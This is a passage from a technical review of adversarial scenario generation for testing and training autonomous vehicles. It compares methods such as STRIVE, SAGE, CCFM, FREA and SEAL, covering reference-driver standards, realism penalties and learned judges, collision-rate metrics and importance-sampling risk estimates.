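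Mei and colleagues then adjust the generator with direct preference optimisation, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse outputs. Each pair contains a path w for the adversary that the expert survived and a path l that it did not. Let G be the probability that the adjusted generator gives a path, and G_ref the probability under the original generator. The training loss for a pair is

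log(1 + e^(−βm)), where m = log[G(w)/G_ref(w)] − log[G(l)/G_ref(l)]

and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start, G equals G_ref, so m is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. With β = 1, doubling the probability of the solvable path and halving that of the other makes m = log 4 and reduces the loss to 0.22. If the expert fails against every candidate path, Mei and colleagues prefer those on which it got further. Such pairs make the generator milder without showing it a solvable path.

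Another network predicts how likely the current ego policy is to succeed in each scenario, based on the policy's actions in a fixed set of test states and in states from the scenario. Training selects scenarios with low predicted success more often. The complete method needed up to 40.6% fewer training steps than the baselines. However, an unsolvable scenario that is not filtered out will always have a low predicted success rate, so the ego vehicle will meet it more often than most.

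FREA provides some independent evidence for the underlying idea. Chen and colleagues trained three ego vehicles, one in ordinary traffic, one against unrestricted adversaries and one against FREA. In ordinary Town05 traffic, the first crashed in 11% of runs, the second in 17% and the third in 3%. The benefit did not carry over to Town02, where all three crashed in 39% or 40% of runs.

### What a competent driver would have avoided

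Some escapes are physically possible but beyond any human driver, such as braking fully with no delay. UN Regulation No. 157 therefore requires an automated system to do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver in situations that the regulation's fixed formulas do not cover. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* explains that the regulation provides two models of how such a driver reacts in three kinds of motorway emergency. These models separate preventable scenarios, in which the system should avoid an accident, from unpreventable ones, in which it can only reduce the accident's severity.

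The shortest gap at which the ego vehicle can avoid a collision by braking depends heavily on the choice of standard. The table shows this gap for an ego vehicle closing at 10 metres per second on a car that holds its speed. The last row is illustrative and does not come from the regulation.

| Standard | Delay before braking | Braking rate | Shortest avoidable gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limit with strong brakes | none | 8 m/s² | 6.3 m |
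| UN cut-in rule | 0.35 s | 6 m/s² | 11.8 m |
| ScenePilot's ego vehicle | none | 3 m/s² | 16.7 m |
| Driver with a one-second response | 1 s | 6 m/s² | 18.3 m |

A physical standard should be the most demanding of these, because it excuses only collisions that the laws of motion make unavoidable. ScenePilot's "physical limit" is less demanding than the UN rule, since Ruan and colleagues assume that the ego vehicle can brake at only 3 metres per second squared. Unless steering helps, their method would treat a cut-in at 14 metres as unsolvable, although the regulation requires the car to handle it.

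Waymo's earlier reference driver, NIEON, represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, and mainly predicts when that driver would react. Waymo (2026) introduced ReD (Reference Driver), which also models whether the driver would brake, swerve or do both. The company describes ReD as a benchmark for a careful and competent human, and uses it to assess how well its own cars avoid crashes. It does not report using ReD to reward an adversary.

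*Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) describes the research behind ReD. The simulated driver estimates another car's distance and speed from how large it looks and how fast it grows in view. It predicts several ways the other car might move, and at first assumes that the car will probably follow the rules. When events go against its plan, it accumulates a measure of surprise and makes a new plan only once the total passes a threshold, which produces a human-like delay. Moving the foot between the pedals takes another 0.2 seconds.

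They adjusted the model by hand to match how people respond when a car ahead brakes suddenly and when an oncoming car crosses into the lane. They then tested it, with the same settings, on a car that fails to yield at a junction, and the model again reproduced many features of how people had responded in a driving simulator. This is good evidence that the model behaves like the people in those studies, but it does not establish that those people were careful and competent enough to serve as a standard. Xiao and colleagues' results, described in the previous section, show how much the choice of model driver can change the count of valid failures.

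To use such a model in adversarial testing, a tester could replace the ego vehicle with the reference driver and run the scenario again. A collision would count against the ego vehicle if the reference driver usually avoided it. The tester would have to decide when the reference driver takes over. In the tailgating example from the previous section, a reference driver who takes over when the car ahead brakes may crash too, and then the collision would not count. One who takes over ten seconds earlier would have kept a longer distance by then. Waymo emphasises that ReD can model such early avoidance as well as last-second reactions, but the test captures it only if the comparison starts early enough.

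The physical standard has the opposite problem. If the calculation starts early enough, almost any collision counts as avoidable, because the car could have stayed parked. Using a reference driver is more sensible, because that driver must decide how cautious to be without knowing what the adversary will do.

### When an unavoidable crash still matters

Testers should arguably keep even unavoidable crashes, since a car can handle them well or badly. In the fast approach, full braking reduces the closing speed at impact from 20 to 9 metres per second, which cuts the impact energy by 80%. Testers who discard this scenario cannot distinguish a car that brakes from one that does nothing.

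Whether a crash is avoidable can depend on how cautiously the car was driving before the hazard appeared. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van 12 metres ahead of the tested car, which can brake at 8 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second the car needs 14 metres to stop, so it hits the pedestrian even if it brakes at once. At 10 metres per second it would need only 6.3 metres. A careful driver might have passed the van more slowly and been able to stop. The driver in Schumann and colleagues' model keeps a margin against situations that could become unavoidable, and prefers a lower impact speed when it cannot avoid a collision.

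Designers who exclude unavoidable crashes can reply that an adversary would otherwise produce little else, because an easy late cut-in would earn the full reward. This is a good reason not to reward every collision equally, but it does not show that unavoidable crashes are useless. Mei and colleagues' argument about training has the same limit. A car that receives the same penalty for every crash learns nothing from an unavoidable one, but it could still learn to brake if the penalty increased with impact speed.

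A better solution is to measure how much worse the ego vehicle did than it could have done. The value function already allows this if h measures impact speed, instead of taking only two values as it does in FREA and SaFeR. An ego vehicle that never brakes in the fast approach hits the other car at 20 metres per second when 9 was possible, so the difference of 11 metres per second counts against it. If it brakes fully from the start, nothing counts against it, even though it still crashes. To find out whether the ego vehicle should have slowed down before the danger appeared, the tester can apply the same measure from an earlier starting point and compare the vehicle with a reference driver instead of the physical optimum.

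## Realism: learned models as judges of the adversary

An avoidable collision can still begin with a manoeuvre that no driver would attempt. Adaptive stress testing discourages such manoeuvres by penalising improbable actions, but Koren and colleagues had to assume the probabilities of their pedestrians' actions. A model trained on recorded traffic can estimate these probabilities. It can also learn habits that are hard to write as a formula, such as how drivers yield to each other at a junction. Designers use learned models to limit the motion that the search can produce, to reward the adversary for driving like people, or to separate useful accidents from useless ones.

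### Searching inside a traffic model

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) introduced STRIVE, which searches inside a learned traffic model. The model takes two seconds of recorded motion and a map, and predicts the next six seconds for every vehicle. It represents each vehicle's future as a latent vector z, which is a list of numbers. One network estimates how probable each z is in the scene, and another, the decoder, turns the vectors into paths. The decoder applies a car's equations of motion, so even an improbable z gives a path that a car could physically follow.

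STRIVE starts from a recorded scene and adjusts the vectors of all vehicles except the ego vehicle to minimise

L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

The first term falls as a vehicle gets closer to the ego vehicle. The other terms rise when the vectors become improbable, when they move far from the recorded scene, and when the other vehicles hit each other or leave the road.

The charge for improbable behaviour is not the same for everyone. The program spreads a total weight of 1 over all vehicles and moments, most of it on the closest approaches to the ego vehicle. If δ_i is the share of vehicle i, and N is the number of vehicles, then

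L_prior = −(1/N) Σ (1 − δ_i) log p(z_i)

A distant vehicle has a share near zero and receives nearly the full penalty from the traffic model, while one with a share of 0.95 receives only 5% of it. Rempe and colleagues relaxed this penalty because the training data contain no collisions, so a strong penalty would leave hardly any vehicle able to hit the ego vehicle. The penalty therefore constrains bystanders tightly and the attacker hardly at all, though the decoder and a separate penalty for leaving the road still restrain the attacker.

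STRIVE caused collisions with a rule-based planner in 27.4% of scenes, compared with 1.2% in the original traffic. A further search found a path that would have let the ego vehicle avoid the collision in 86.8% of these cases. Rempe and colleagues also compared STRIVE with a search that alters one vehicle's path directly, without a traffic model. In this comparison, the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path, and the results cover only scenes in which both methods caused a collision.

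| | Direct search | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary's acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Adversary leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded path | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
| Improbability under STRIVE's own model | 963 | 323 |
| Collision avoidable | 73.4% | 83.5% |

STRIVE has an advantage on the improbability score because its search used the model that computes the score. STRIVE also does better on acceleration and distance to recorded paths, which do not depend on that model.

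The collisions exposed a limitation of the rule-based planner, which could not change lanes to avoid a head-on crash. But some collisions were not useful, even though the motion was plausible. Collisions from behind were the type most often impossible to avoid, and Rempe and colleagues attribute many of them to a negligent driver behind the ego vehicle.

### A reward for driving like people

Hao, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors*, put the learned model into the reward instead. They first trained an imitation driver with two competing networks. One network drives, and the other, the discriminator, learns to distinguish its actions from those of recorded human drivers. The driving network is rewarded when the discriminator classifies its actions as human.

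The adversary then learns from

r = closeness + collision + 0.02 × naturalness

Closeness is the fraction of the initial distance to the ego vehicle that the adversary has closed. The collision term is 1 for hitting the ego vehicle and −1 for hitting anyone else. Naturalness is 1 − KL/25, clipped to the range 0 to 1. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities of the adversary and the imitation driver. It is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

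With these numbers, the adversary loses very little reward by driving unnaturally. If it starts 50 metres away, moving one metre closer earns 0.02 more per step, as much as the difference between the least and the most natural driving. Yet when Hao and colleagues added the realism term, the rate of collisions with the ego vehicle fell from 62.8% to 42.2% in 2,000 simulated runs based on highway recordings. Part of this drop may have occurred because a small reward can decide between two equally dangerous manoeuvres, or the code may have scaled the terms differently.

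The naturalness reward discouraged extreme actions but did not rule them out. The adversary's strongest acceleration fell from 10.6 to 6.3 metres per second squared, which is still three times the maximum in normal simulated traffic. Its steering angle still reached 1.6 radians, or 94 degrees. If this is the angle of the front wheels, no ordinary car can reach it.

Hao and colleagues combine danger and naturalness in one score, and report a gain of 44% on the highway and 1% at a junction. Rescaling the danger reward from [−1, 1] to [0, 1] and then weighting both equally reproduces their figures. The 1% gain is not evidence of an improvement, because it depends on this rescaling. Without it, the junction score would fall by about 12%, since the adversary there lost more in danger than it gained in naturalness.

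### Learning which accidents are useful

A learned model can also judge the accident itself. *AED* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) counts an accident as useful if the tested car is responsible and the accident is of a chosen type, such as a collision while the tested car changes lanes to the left.

A language model first writes six candidate reward functions for each type of accident. Qiu and colleagues train adversaries with all six, and a person watches videos of the results and selects the best function. The selected rewards still produce many unwanted accidents, so the program collects runs from adversaries trained for different accident types and pairs each useful accident with one that is useless or of another type. A reward model learns from these pairs with the same loss that Mei and colleagues used, log(1 + e^(−βm)), except that β is 1 and m is the useful run's total reward minus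 the other run's. A new adversary then trains on the original and learned rewards together.

This is preference learning, but the program builds each pair of accidents from labels, without anyone comparing the two. The reward model therefore learns to reproduce the criteria behind those labels, including their mistakes.

When Qiu and colleagues added the learned reward, the share of runs with a useful left-lane-change accident rose from 32.2% to 88.9% in their most striking result, a highway test with three adversaries against a controller trained by reinforcement learning. Across 36 combinations of road, controller, accident type and number of adversaries, the rate rose in 29, stayed the same in three and fell in four. At a roundabout the rate never exceeded 25%, so the learned reward helped little where the adversaries rarely caused useful accidents without it.

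### Choosing the balance at test time

Hao and colleagues fixed the balance between danger and realism before training. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment*, let the tester choose it afterwards. Their generator, SAGE, starts from a motion model trained on recorded traffic, which proposes 32 paths for the adversary in each scene. The reward for danger is

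R = 10 × (1 − t/T) if the cars collide at time t in a run of length T

R = e^(−0.2d) if they do not collide, where d is the smallest distance between their centres in metres

A collision a tenth of the way through the run earns 9 points, and one halfway through earns 5. Nie and colleagues reward early collisions more because they are usually more critical and harder to avoid. For a tester who wants avoidable failures, that difficulty is a reason to reward them less. Oddly, the formula also gives a collision in the last 5% of a run fewer points than passing the ego vehicle with 3 metres between the vehicles' centres.

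Nie and colleagues wrote a separate penalty P by hand to cover unrealistic motion. The learned model generates the paths, and the penalty formula scores them. The penalty grows when acceleration exceeds 7 metres per second squared, when the car turns too sharply, or when it spins at low speed. Because the penalty increases smoothly, even a car driving straight at constant speed has a penalty of about 2.1.

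Nie and colleagues train two versions of the motion model by direct preference optimisation, the method Mei and colleagues used to make scenarios solvable. One version is trained to generate paths with a high value of 0.9R − 0.1P, and the other is trained with the weights reversed. At test time, the program averages the two networks' parameters in a proportion the tester chooses. The resulting model generates new paths, and the program picks the one that scores best under the tester's weighting of R and P.

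The table gives results on recorded Waymo scenes. CAT picks the path most likely to cause a collision among those generated by the same original motion model, and the rule-based method bends the adversary's path towards the ego vehicle's. The penalties come from the tests in which the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path.

| Generator | Collisions, replayed ego vehicle | Collisions, trained ego vehicle | Penalty for behaviour | Penalty for motion |
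|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE, weight on danger 0 | 16.3% | 11.2% | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| SAGE, weight on danger 0.5 | 50.4% | 13.7% | 0.48 | 2.06 |
| SAGE, weight on danger 1 | 76.2% | 28.4% | 1.43 | 2.48 |
| CAT | 94.9% | 30.3% | 8.94 | 3.14 |
| Rule-based | 100% | 65.6% | 2.80 | 5.61 |

Raising SAGE's weight produces more collisions but less realistic scenarios, and the loss of realism per additional collision grows. Moving the weight from 0 to 0.5 raises the collision rate with the replayed ego vehicle by 34 percentage points and the realism penalty by 0.2 points. Moving it from 0.5 to 1 raises the collision rate by another 26 percentage points and the penalty by 1.4 points, about eight times as much penalty per percentage point. Against an ego vehicle that can react, moving the weight from 0 to 0.5 raises the collision rate by only 2.5 percentage points.

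SAGE was trained on this penalty and CAT was not, so the comparison favours SAGE. When Nie and colleagues instead compared the overall distributions of speed and acceleration with those in the recordings, SAGE at full danger was further from real traffic than CAT. They suggest that SAGE finds coherent but rare behaviour. The gap could also mean that the hand-written penalty misses some aspect of realism, and these measurements can't show which explanation is right.

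### What a weighted sum allows

With a weight of 0.9 on danger and 0.1 on the penalty, one extra point of danger offsets nine extra points of penalty. The example below uses Nie and colleagues' formula for danger, but the two paths and their penalties are invented. The last column shows the result of rejecting any path with a penalty above 5.

| Path | Danger R | Penalty P | 0.9R − 0.1P | Constraint P ≤ 5 |
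|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal lane change, collision 70% of the way through | 3 | 2.2 | 2.48 | allowed |
| Sharp turn across the road, collision 10% of the way through | 9 | 12 | 6.90 | rejected |

The weighted sum selects the sharp turn, and would do so even if its penalty were 56. The constraint rules out any scenario with a penalty above 5, however dangerous, so the search returns the lane change.

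A tester could get the same choice from a weighted sum by lowering the weight on danger below 0.62, but that threshold depends on these two paths, and the same weight may fail in another scene. The constraint also has a weakness, because penalties below the limit don't lower the adversary's reward. The adversary can therefore drive with a penalty of 4.9, just as it can cut in barely outside the safe distance under a fault rule.

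Nie and colleagues object to enforcing road boundaries with a weighted sum, because a path through a building is invalid, not just less desirable. In their training pairs, any path that stays on the road and avoids other traffic ranks above any path that doesn't, whatever the danger reward. Compared with a weighted penalty, this reduced measured violations by 27% for crossed lines and 37% for crashes into objects, with nearly the same collision rate. Without a map rule, the adversary learned to take shortcuts off the road. The rule is strict only in the training pairs, and slightly more than 10% of the trained model's paths still broke it. A tester who wants no violations has to reject those paths when the model produces them.

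*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) starts with a constraint and replaces it with a weighted sum. Its adversary may at first differ from a traffic model only up to a fixed KL divergence. To make the problem tractable, the method then charges τ for each unit of divergence instead. The best adversary under this charge selects each path with a probability proportional to

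p × e^(−J/τ)

where p is the path's probability under the traffic model and J is the total reward that the ego vehicle earns when it meets that path. A path that costs the ego vehicle 7τ more than another makes up for being about 1,000 times less likely. Only a path with a probability of exactly zero is excluded.

Even the original constraint would allow some extreme behaviour, because it limits an average. If an adversary drives normally in 99% of runs and in the remaining 1% performs a manoeuvre that the traffic model expects once in a million runs, its divergence is only 0.08.

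### How an adversary can game a learned judge

A realism constraint is limited by the accuracy of the model that measures realism. Recorded traffic contains very few crashes, so the model has little or no data on the last seconds before one, where the adversary searches. It may rate a dangerous manoeuvre that people do make as unrealistic, or one that nobody would make as realistic.

An adversary can exploit only the second error. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts one in 1,000 implausible paths. A tester who checks 50 random implausible paths will probably see no error. A search through 100,000 implausible paths will find about 100 that the judge accepts, and if those are also the most dangerous, the reward will favour them.

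Several designs show signs of this weakness. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Critical Scenario Generation Via Reinforcement Learning Based Editing*, use a learned model to penalise unlikely changes to a scene. They found that its score can become huge for outliers, so they rescaled it to keep training stable. Rescaling can also narrow the difference in penalty between an odd manoeuvre and an absurd one. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback for Realistic Traffic Simulation* (2023) trained a judge on people's judgements of which traffic looked more realistic. The judge's accuracy levelled off quickly and then varied more as the training data grew, possibly because of overfitting. The final version used only 200 training examples.

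Direct evidence that a test adversary has fooled a learned judge of realism is missing. The closest case in driving concerns ordinary simulated traffic. Konstantinidis, Sackmann and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation*, trained simulated drivers with a discriminator as the source of reward. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an action came from a real driver, the reward per step is

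log D − log(1 − D)

The discriminator usually classifies simulated driving as simulated, so the reward is usually negative. At D = 0.2 the reward is −1.39 per step, or −139 over 100 steps. A run ends when a car crashes or leaves the road, so a driver that crashes after three steps gets a total of only about −4. As a result, the simulated drivers often learned to end the run as fast as possible.

These drivers reduced their losses by ending the episode early rather than by fooling the discriminator. A more accurate discriminator made this worse because it gave lower rewards. An earlier remedy was to add 5 to the reward at every step. Konstantinidis and colleagues instead adjust the added amount during training to keep the average reward at a chosen level. In a test adversary, the same negative reward would add to the incentive to crash early that the collision bonus already creates. Hao and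 colleagues' naturalness reward avoids this problem because it can't be negative.

Qiu and colleagues' judge is better suited to this task than one trained on normal traffic, because it learned from crashes that adversaries had caused. The next adversary may still cause crashes unlike those in the training data. However, the rise from 32.2% to 88.9% was in accidents for which the tested car was responsible, not in the judge's score. That rate should not have risen so much if the adversary had only exploited the judge's errors.

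### Rare behaviour that a test needs

Limits on realism can also be too strict. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes in its review of earlier methods that searching for danger alone can produce unrealistic behaviour, while strict limits on realism may make the adversary less effective. STRIVE, for example, needed a weaker realism penalty on the attacker to produce any collisions.

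The problem grows as the tested car improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization* argues that the car's remaining weaknesses shift to situations to which the traffic model assigns almost no probability. If such a manoeuvre has a probability of one in a million, a generator that proposes 32 paths per scene will produce it about once in 31,000 scenes. The method therefore keeps retraining its generator on the paths that the current car handles worst, but this also moves the generator away from the recorded traffic that made it realistic.

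Even a one-in-a-million event matters for a large fleet. If some reckless manoeuvre happens once every 10 million miles, Waymo's cars would have met it about 27 times in the 271 million miles they had driven by June 2026. A tester who discards every improbable scenario would never find out how the software responds to it.

Relaxing realism can also make the ego vehicle drive worse when it trains on the scenarios. Nie and colleagues trained one ego vehicle against the rule-based adversary and another against SAGE. In ordinary recorded traffic, the first vehicle crashed in 13% of runs, compared with 16% for the second. But it drove about a third more slowly and completed only 63% of its route on average, compared with 77%. Unrealistic attacks may have taught it to be too cautious, although SAGE's gradual increase in difficulty could also explain part of the difference.

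Liu, Zhang and colleagues usefully separate impossible behaviour from rare behaviour. They call physical feasibility a hard constraint and reasonable driving a soft one that a dangerous scenario may violate. No driver can break the laws of motion, so a strict physical limit removes nothing that a car could meet on the road. A strict limit on rarity would remove some scenarios that a car could meet, and it would rely on the learned model's estimates for rare behaviour, where they are weakest.

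More data from real crashes could improve those estimates. *RCG* (2025) bases its adversary's behaviour on patterns in such data. But crash records mostly describe collisions between human drivers, so they may not include the behaviour that only self-driving software fails to handle.

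## Scoring the generators: collision rates and better evidence

To show that a new generator improves on earlier ones, researchers most often report the collision rate, the share of runs in which the ego vehicle crashes. It has the same weakness as a reward that treats all collisions alike, because a generator can raise it with crashes that are useless to engineers.

Papers disagree on whether frequent or high-speed collisions count for or against a generator, so the same set of crashes could rank first in one paper and last in another. In *CCFM*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) count frequent and fast collisions in a generator's favour. In *FREA*, Chen and colleagues prefer a low collision rate because they want near misses. In *SEAL*, Stoler, Navarro and colleagues (2024) treat a lower impact speed as an improvement.

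### A score for frequent and fast collisions

CCFM starts from recorded traffic and picks a nearby car and a type of collision (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on). A traffic model turns random noise into a plausible series of actions for that car. CCFM corrects the actions at every stage so that the predicted collision has the intended contact point, angle and closing speed.

Li and colleagues summarise the danger of the results in a criticality score:

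score = ½ (C/C_max + S/S_max)

C is the collision rate and S is the average relative speed at impact. C_max and S_max are the highest values among the methods compared. (The printed definition also multiplies C by the share of collisions of the intended type, but the published scores in the main comparison match the formula only without this factor.) The table gives results for eight-second runs on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded traffic. The last column is calculated from the collision rates and the share of rear impacts.

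| Method | Collision rate | Impact speed | Criticality score | Impacts on the ego vehicle's rear | Collision rate without rear impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCDiff | 4.0% | 0.3 m/s | 0.10 | 26.6% | 2.9% |
| STRIVE | 20.8% | 1.9 m/s | 0.56 | 18.4% | 17.0% |
| SAFE-SIM | 25.8% | 0.8 m/s | 0.42 | 10.2% | 23.2% |
| CCFM | 46.4% | 2.8 m/s | 1.00 | 50.5% | 23.0% |

CCFM's lead over SAFE-SIM in collision rate comes entirely from impacts on the ego vehicle's rear. Excluding those impacts is only a rough correction, because the ego vehicle may have caused some of them by merging too closely, and the adversary may have caused many of the other collisions.

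CCFM's constraints probably contribute to the rear impacts. For a rear-end collision, they require the adversary to travel in the ego vehicle's direction and at least 2 metres per second faster. Only an adversary that hits the ego vehicle from behind can satisfy this, because when the ego vehicle fails to brake and runs into the adversary, the ego vehicle is the faster car.

The score also doesn't measure whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. When they tested CCFM against three planners, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 51.6% of scenes and PDM, which has explicit collision avoidance, crashed in 36.1%. A better planner can evidently avoid some of these attacks, but the adversary adapted to each planner, so the planners did not face identical attacks.

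Because the score is relative, adding a method to the comparison can change the order of the others. Suppose generator A causes collisions in 50% of scenes with an impact speed of 2 metres per second, and generator B causes them in 20% of scenes at 4 metres per second. A scores 0.75 and B scores 0.70. Adding a third generator that causes collisions in every scene at 1 metre per second lowers A's score to 0.50 and B's to 0.60, so B now ranks higher. CCFM scores 1.00, 0.82 and 0.96 in different tables of the paper with the same collision rate and impact speed.

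Li and colleagues also report a realism score, which is 0.72 for CCFM, 1.00 for CCDiff and 0.83 for SAFE-SIM. It combines how often cars leave the road with how closely their acceleration and jerk match recorded traffic, but it covers only the surrounding cars, which the method leaves free to drive normally. In runs that ended in a collision, CCFM's adversary left the road in 10.0% of cases and was on average 12.0 metres from its recorded path, which puts it between SAFE-SIM (8.7% and 8.1 metres) and STRIVE (11.2% and 15.9 metres). Distance from the recorded path is a crude measure of realism, because a driver who takes a different exit is also far from that path.

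### Scoring a generator by its own criterion

CCFM requires a minimum closing speed, such as 7 metres per second for a head-on collision, and its criticality score rises with impact speed. When Li and colleagues added this requirement, the collision rate fell from 48.4% to 46.4%, but the average impact speed rose from 2.6 to 2.8 metres per second and the score from 0.94 to 0.96. This is a mild case of circular evaluation, in which researchers build a criterion into a generator and then judge the generator by it.

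A good result in a circular evaluation shows that the search worked, but not that the criterion identifies useful failures, because a generator that exploits a gap in the criterion gets credit for every failure it finds there.

Among the methods described earlier, Dynasto is the clearest case of a generator that is rewarded for valid failures and then scored by the same rules. This favours it over Doreste and colleagues' adversary. Humeniuk and colleagues' comparison of Dynasto with their own reinforcement learning adversary is fairer, because both methods pursue the same kind of failure. The 50 hand-labelled scenarios can't test the rules independently, because Humeniuk and colleagues used them for calibration. Their inspection of recorded failures is better evidence, although they knew which method had produced the recordings. They have published the recordings, so others can repeat the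 inspection.

FREA's evaluation is partly circular because its infeasible ratio relies on the same learned region that guided the adversary. Its collision rates and its tests with a second planner do not rely on that region, and neither do the near misses, which Chen and colleagues measured by time to collision and post-encroachment time. FREA produced about as many near misses as the adversary with a fixed penalty for leaving the region. Its advantage is therefore that it causes fewer collisions. Its lower infeasible ratio needs to be confirmed with a planner that supplied no data for the region.

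In AuthSim, Yang and colleagues reward the adversary for its position ahead of the ego vehicle and report a 5% longer cut-in distance and 27% more time between cut-in and impact. The distance is close to what the reward already measures. The time is a more independent result, but the 27% is the gain over the adversary trained on the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). The gain is 19% over the adversary trained on time to brake (TTB), which left more time than the DRAC one. AuthSim's label for valid collisions isn't part of the reward, but both allow late cut-ins, so the label can't be used to detect that weakness.

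*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) uses one formal specification both to shape the attack and to decide which results to accept. A language model drafts the specification from a description. Rejecting scenarios that violate the specification is sensible quality control, but the number accepted measures only how well the generator follows it.

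Researchers could check each generator independently by applying a criterion that wasn't used in training or calibration to a random sample of its scenarios. For example, people who don't know which generator produced a scenario could judge whether the ego vehicle made a mistake, or a reference driver from another research group could take the ego vehicle's place. The sample has to come from the finished generator, because a rule that works on 50 ordinary scenarios may fail on scenarios that an adversary has optimised against it.

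### From collision rate to crash risk

Even if every collision in a test is valid, the collision rate does not estimate how often the car would crash on the road. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the same planner crashed far more often against unrestricted adversaries than against FREA's, and least often in ordinary traffic.

Suppose a car in the next lane makes a sharp cut-in in one of every 10,000 encounters. The ego vehicle crashes in 20% of these cut-ins and never otherwise, so its risk per encounter is 0.0001 × 0.2 = 0.00002, or one crash in 50,000. An adversary that cuts in sharply in half of its runs will cause about 100 crashes in 1,000 runs, a collision rate of 10%, which is 5,000 times the real risk.

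Importance sampling corrects for this by weighting each run. If p(x) is the probability of run x in normal traffic and q(x) is its probability with the adversary, the estimated risk over n runs is

risk = (1/n) Σ f(x_i) × p(x_i)/q(x_i)

where f is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. In the example, each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, and the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00002, which is correct. The relative error is about 10%. Random draws from normal traffic would need about five million runs for the same precision.

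The correction works only if the adversary sometimes produces every kind of crash that could happen in normal traffic. If sudden braking by the car ahead causes another crash in every 50,000 encounters, but the adversary never brakes suddenly, the real risk doubles and the estimate stays the same. An adversary that always takes the highest-scoring action can't support a reliable estimate because it never tries most other actions. The estimate also depends on the traffic model. If sharp cut-ins are ten times as common in real traffic as in the model, the real risk is ten times the estimate.

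Long runs add another difficulty, because a run's weight is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a normal driver brakes with probability 0.1 at each step and otherwise carries on, while the adversary brakes with probability 0.5. The average squared weight for one step is (0.1² + 0.9²)/0.5 = 1.64. Over 40 independent steps, the average squared weight is 1.64^40, or about 400 million, so a few runs with enormous weights dominate the estimate. If the adversary departs from normal driving at only one step, the average squared weight for the whole run is still 1.64.

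Feng, Yan and colleagues used this approach in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), which introduced NADE. As Yang and colleagues describe it, NADE builds its traffic from recorded driving and applies importance sampling to selected vehicles. It alters only a small number of steps, at crucial moments. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) trains the adversary by removing the states that don't matter for safety and joining the critical ones. This addresses the "curse of rarity" that Liu and Feng describe.

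Kulkarni, Zhang and Behl (2024), in *CRASH*, object that methods based on recorded driving are limited to manoeuvres in the recordings. This limit affects a risk estimate only if the missing manoeuvres happen on real roads, but a tester can't learn that from the recordings alone.

Later methods often keep part of this approach but leave out the risk estimate. FREA also takes control of selected vehicles at critical moments, but the collision rates Chen and colleagues report for it are unweighted. Warner and colleagues tested diffusion-based sampling on a truck planner. This method can show which kinds of failure are most common, but it doesn't by itself show how often the truck fails.

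A generator can be good for estimating risk but poor for finding faults. In AuthSim's comparison, many of NADE's collisions involved another car striking the ego vehicle. Those crashes belong in a risk estimate because they can injure passengers no matter who is to blame, but they give engineers little to fix.

### Training a car on the scenarios

Researchers can also judge scenarios by training a driving policy on them and measuring whether it crashes less often. The result is much more informative if the test scenes come from a source other than the generator.

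In CRASH, Kulkarni and colleagues simulate two cars on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv and reward the adversary for collisions and for a short time to collision. They train the adversary against the ego vehicle, then the ego vehicle against the adversary, and repeat this for five cycles. In one version, each car trains only against its latest opponent. The final ego vehicle in that version had lost its ability to handle the four earlier adversaries. It crashed in 58% to 62% of runs against each of them, compared with 20% against the newest.

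In another version, each car trains against opponents drawn at random from all earlier cycles. The ego vehicle's average crash rate fell from 64% to 38%, mostly in the first cycle. In a third version, which favours stronger opponents, the rate went from 56% to 58%. However, the averages are not directly comparable across versions, because each covers only the five adversaries from that version's own training. Kulkarni and colleagues report no crash rates for the retrained cars in ordinary traffic or against adversaries from other methods.

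Stoler and colleagues criticise this kind of evaluation and also test on recorded scenes. Their generator, SEAL, starts with possible paths for the adversary in a recorded Waymo scene. A neural network predicts how close each path would bring the adversary to the ego vehicle and how much the ego vehicle would have to change its path. SEAL uses the sum of the two predictions to choose the adversary's path, so forcing the ego vehicle to brake or swerve counts even without a collision. Shortly before the expected encounter, a learned policy takes control of the adversary and reacts to the ego vehicle.

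The ego vehicles trained on 400 scenes, with adversaries from SEAL, CAT or GOOSE, or with none. GOOSE learns to alter a car's recorded path until it causes a collision. The hard test uses 100 real scenes with high scores for safety relevance. Success means reaching the destination without crashing or leaving the road. Each figure is the median of four training runs.

| Adversary in training | Crashes, CAT's scenarios | Crashes, hard real scenes | Success, hard real scenes |
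|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 38% | 28% |
| GOOSE | 47% | 42% | 19% |
| CAT | 32% | 38% | 24% |
| SEAL | 32% | 29% | 38% |

Training against CAT helped substantially on CAT's scenarios but did not change the crash rate in the hard real scenes. If evaluated only on CAT's scenarios, CAT and SEAL would have tied on crashes. CAT also generated slightly more dangerous scenarios than SEAL, with the tested ego vehicles succeeding in 29.6% of CAT's scenarios and 31.9% of SEAL's.

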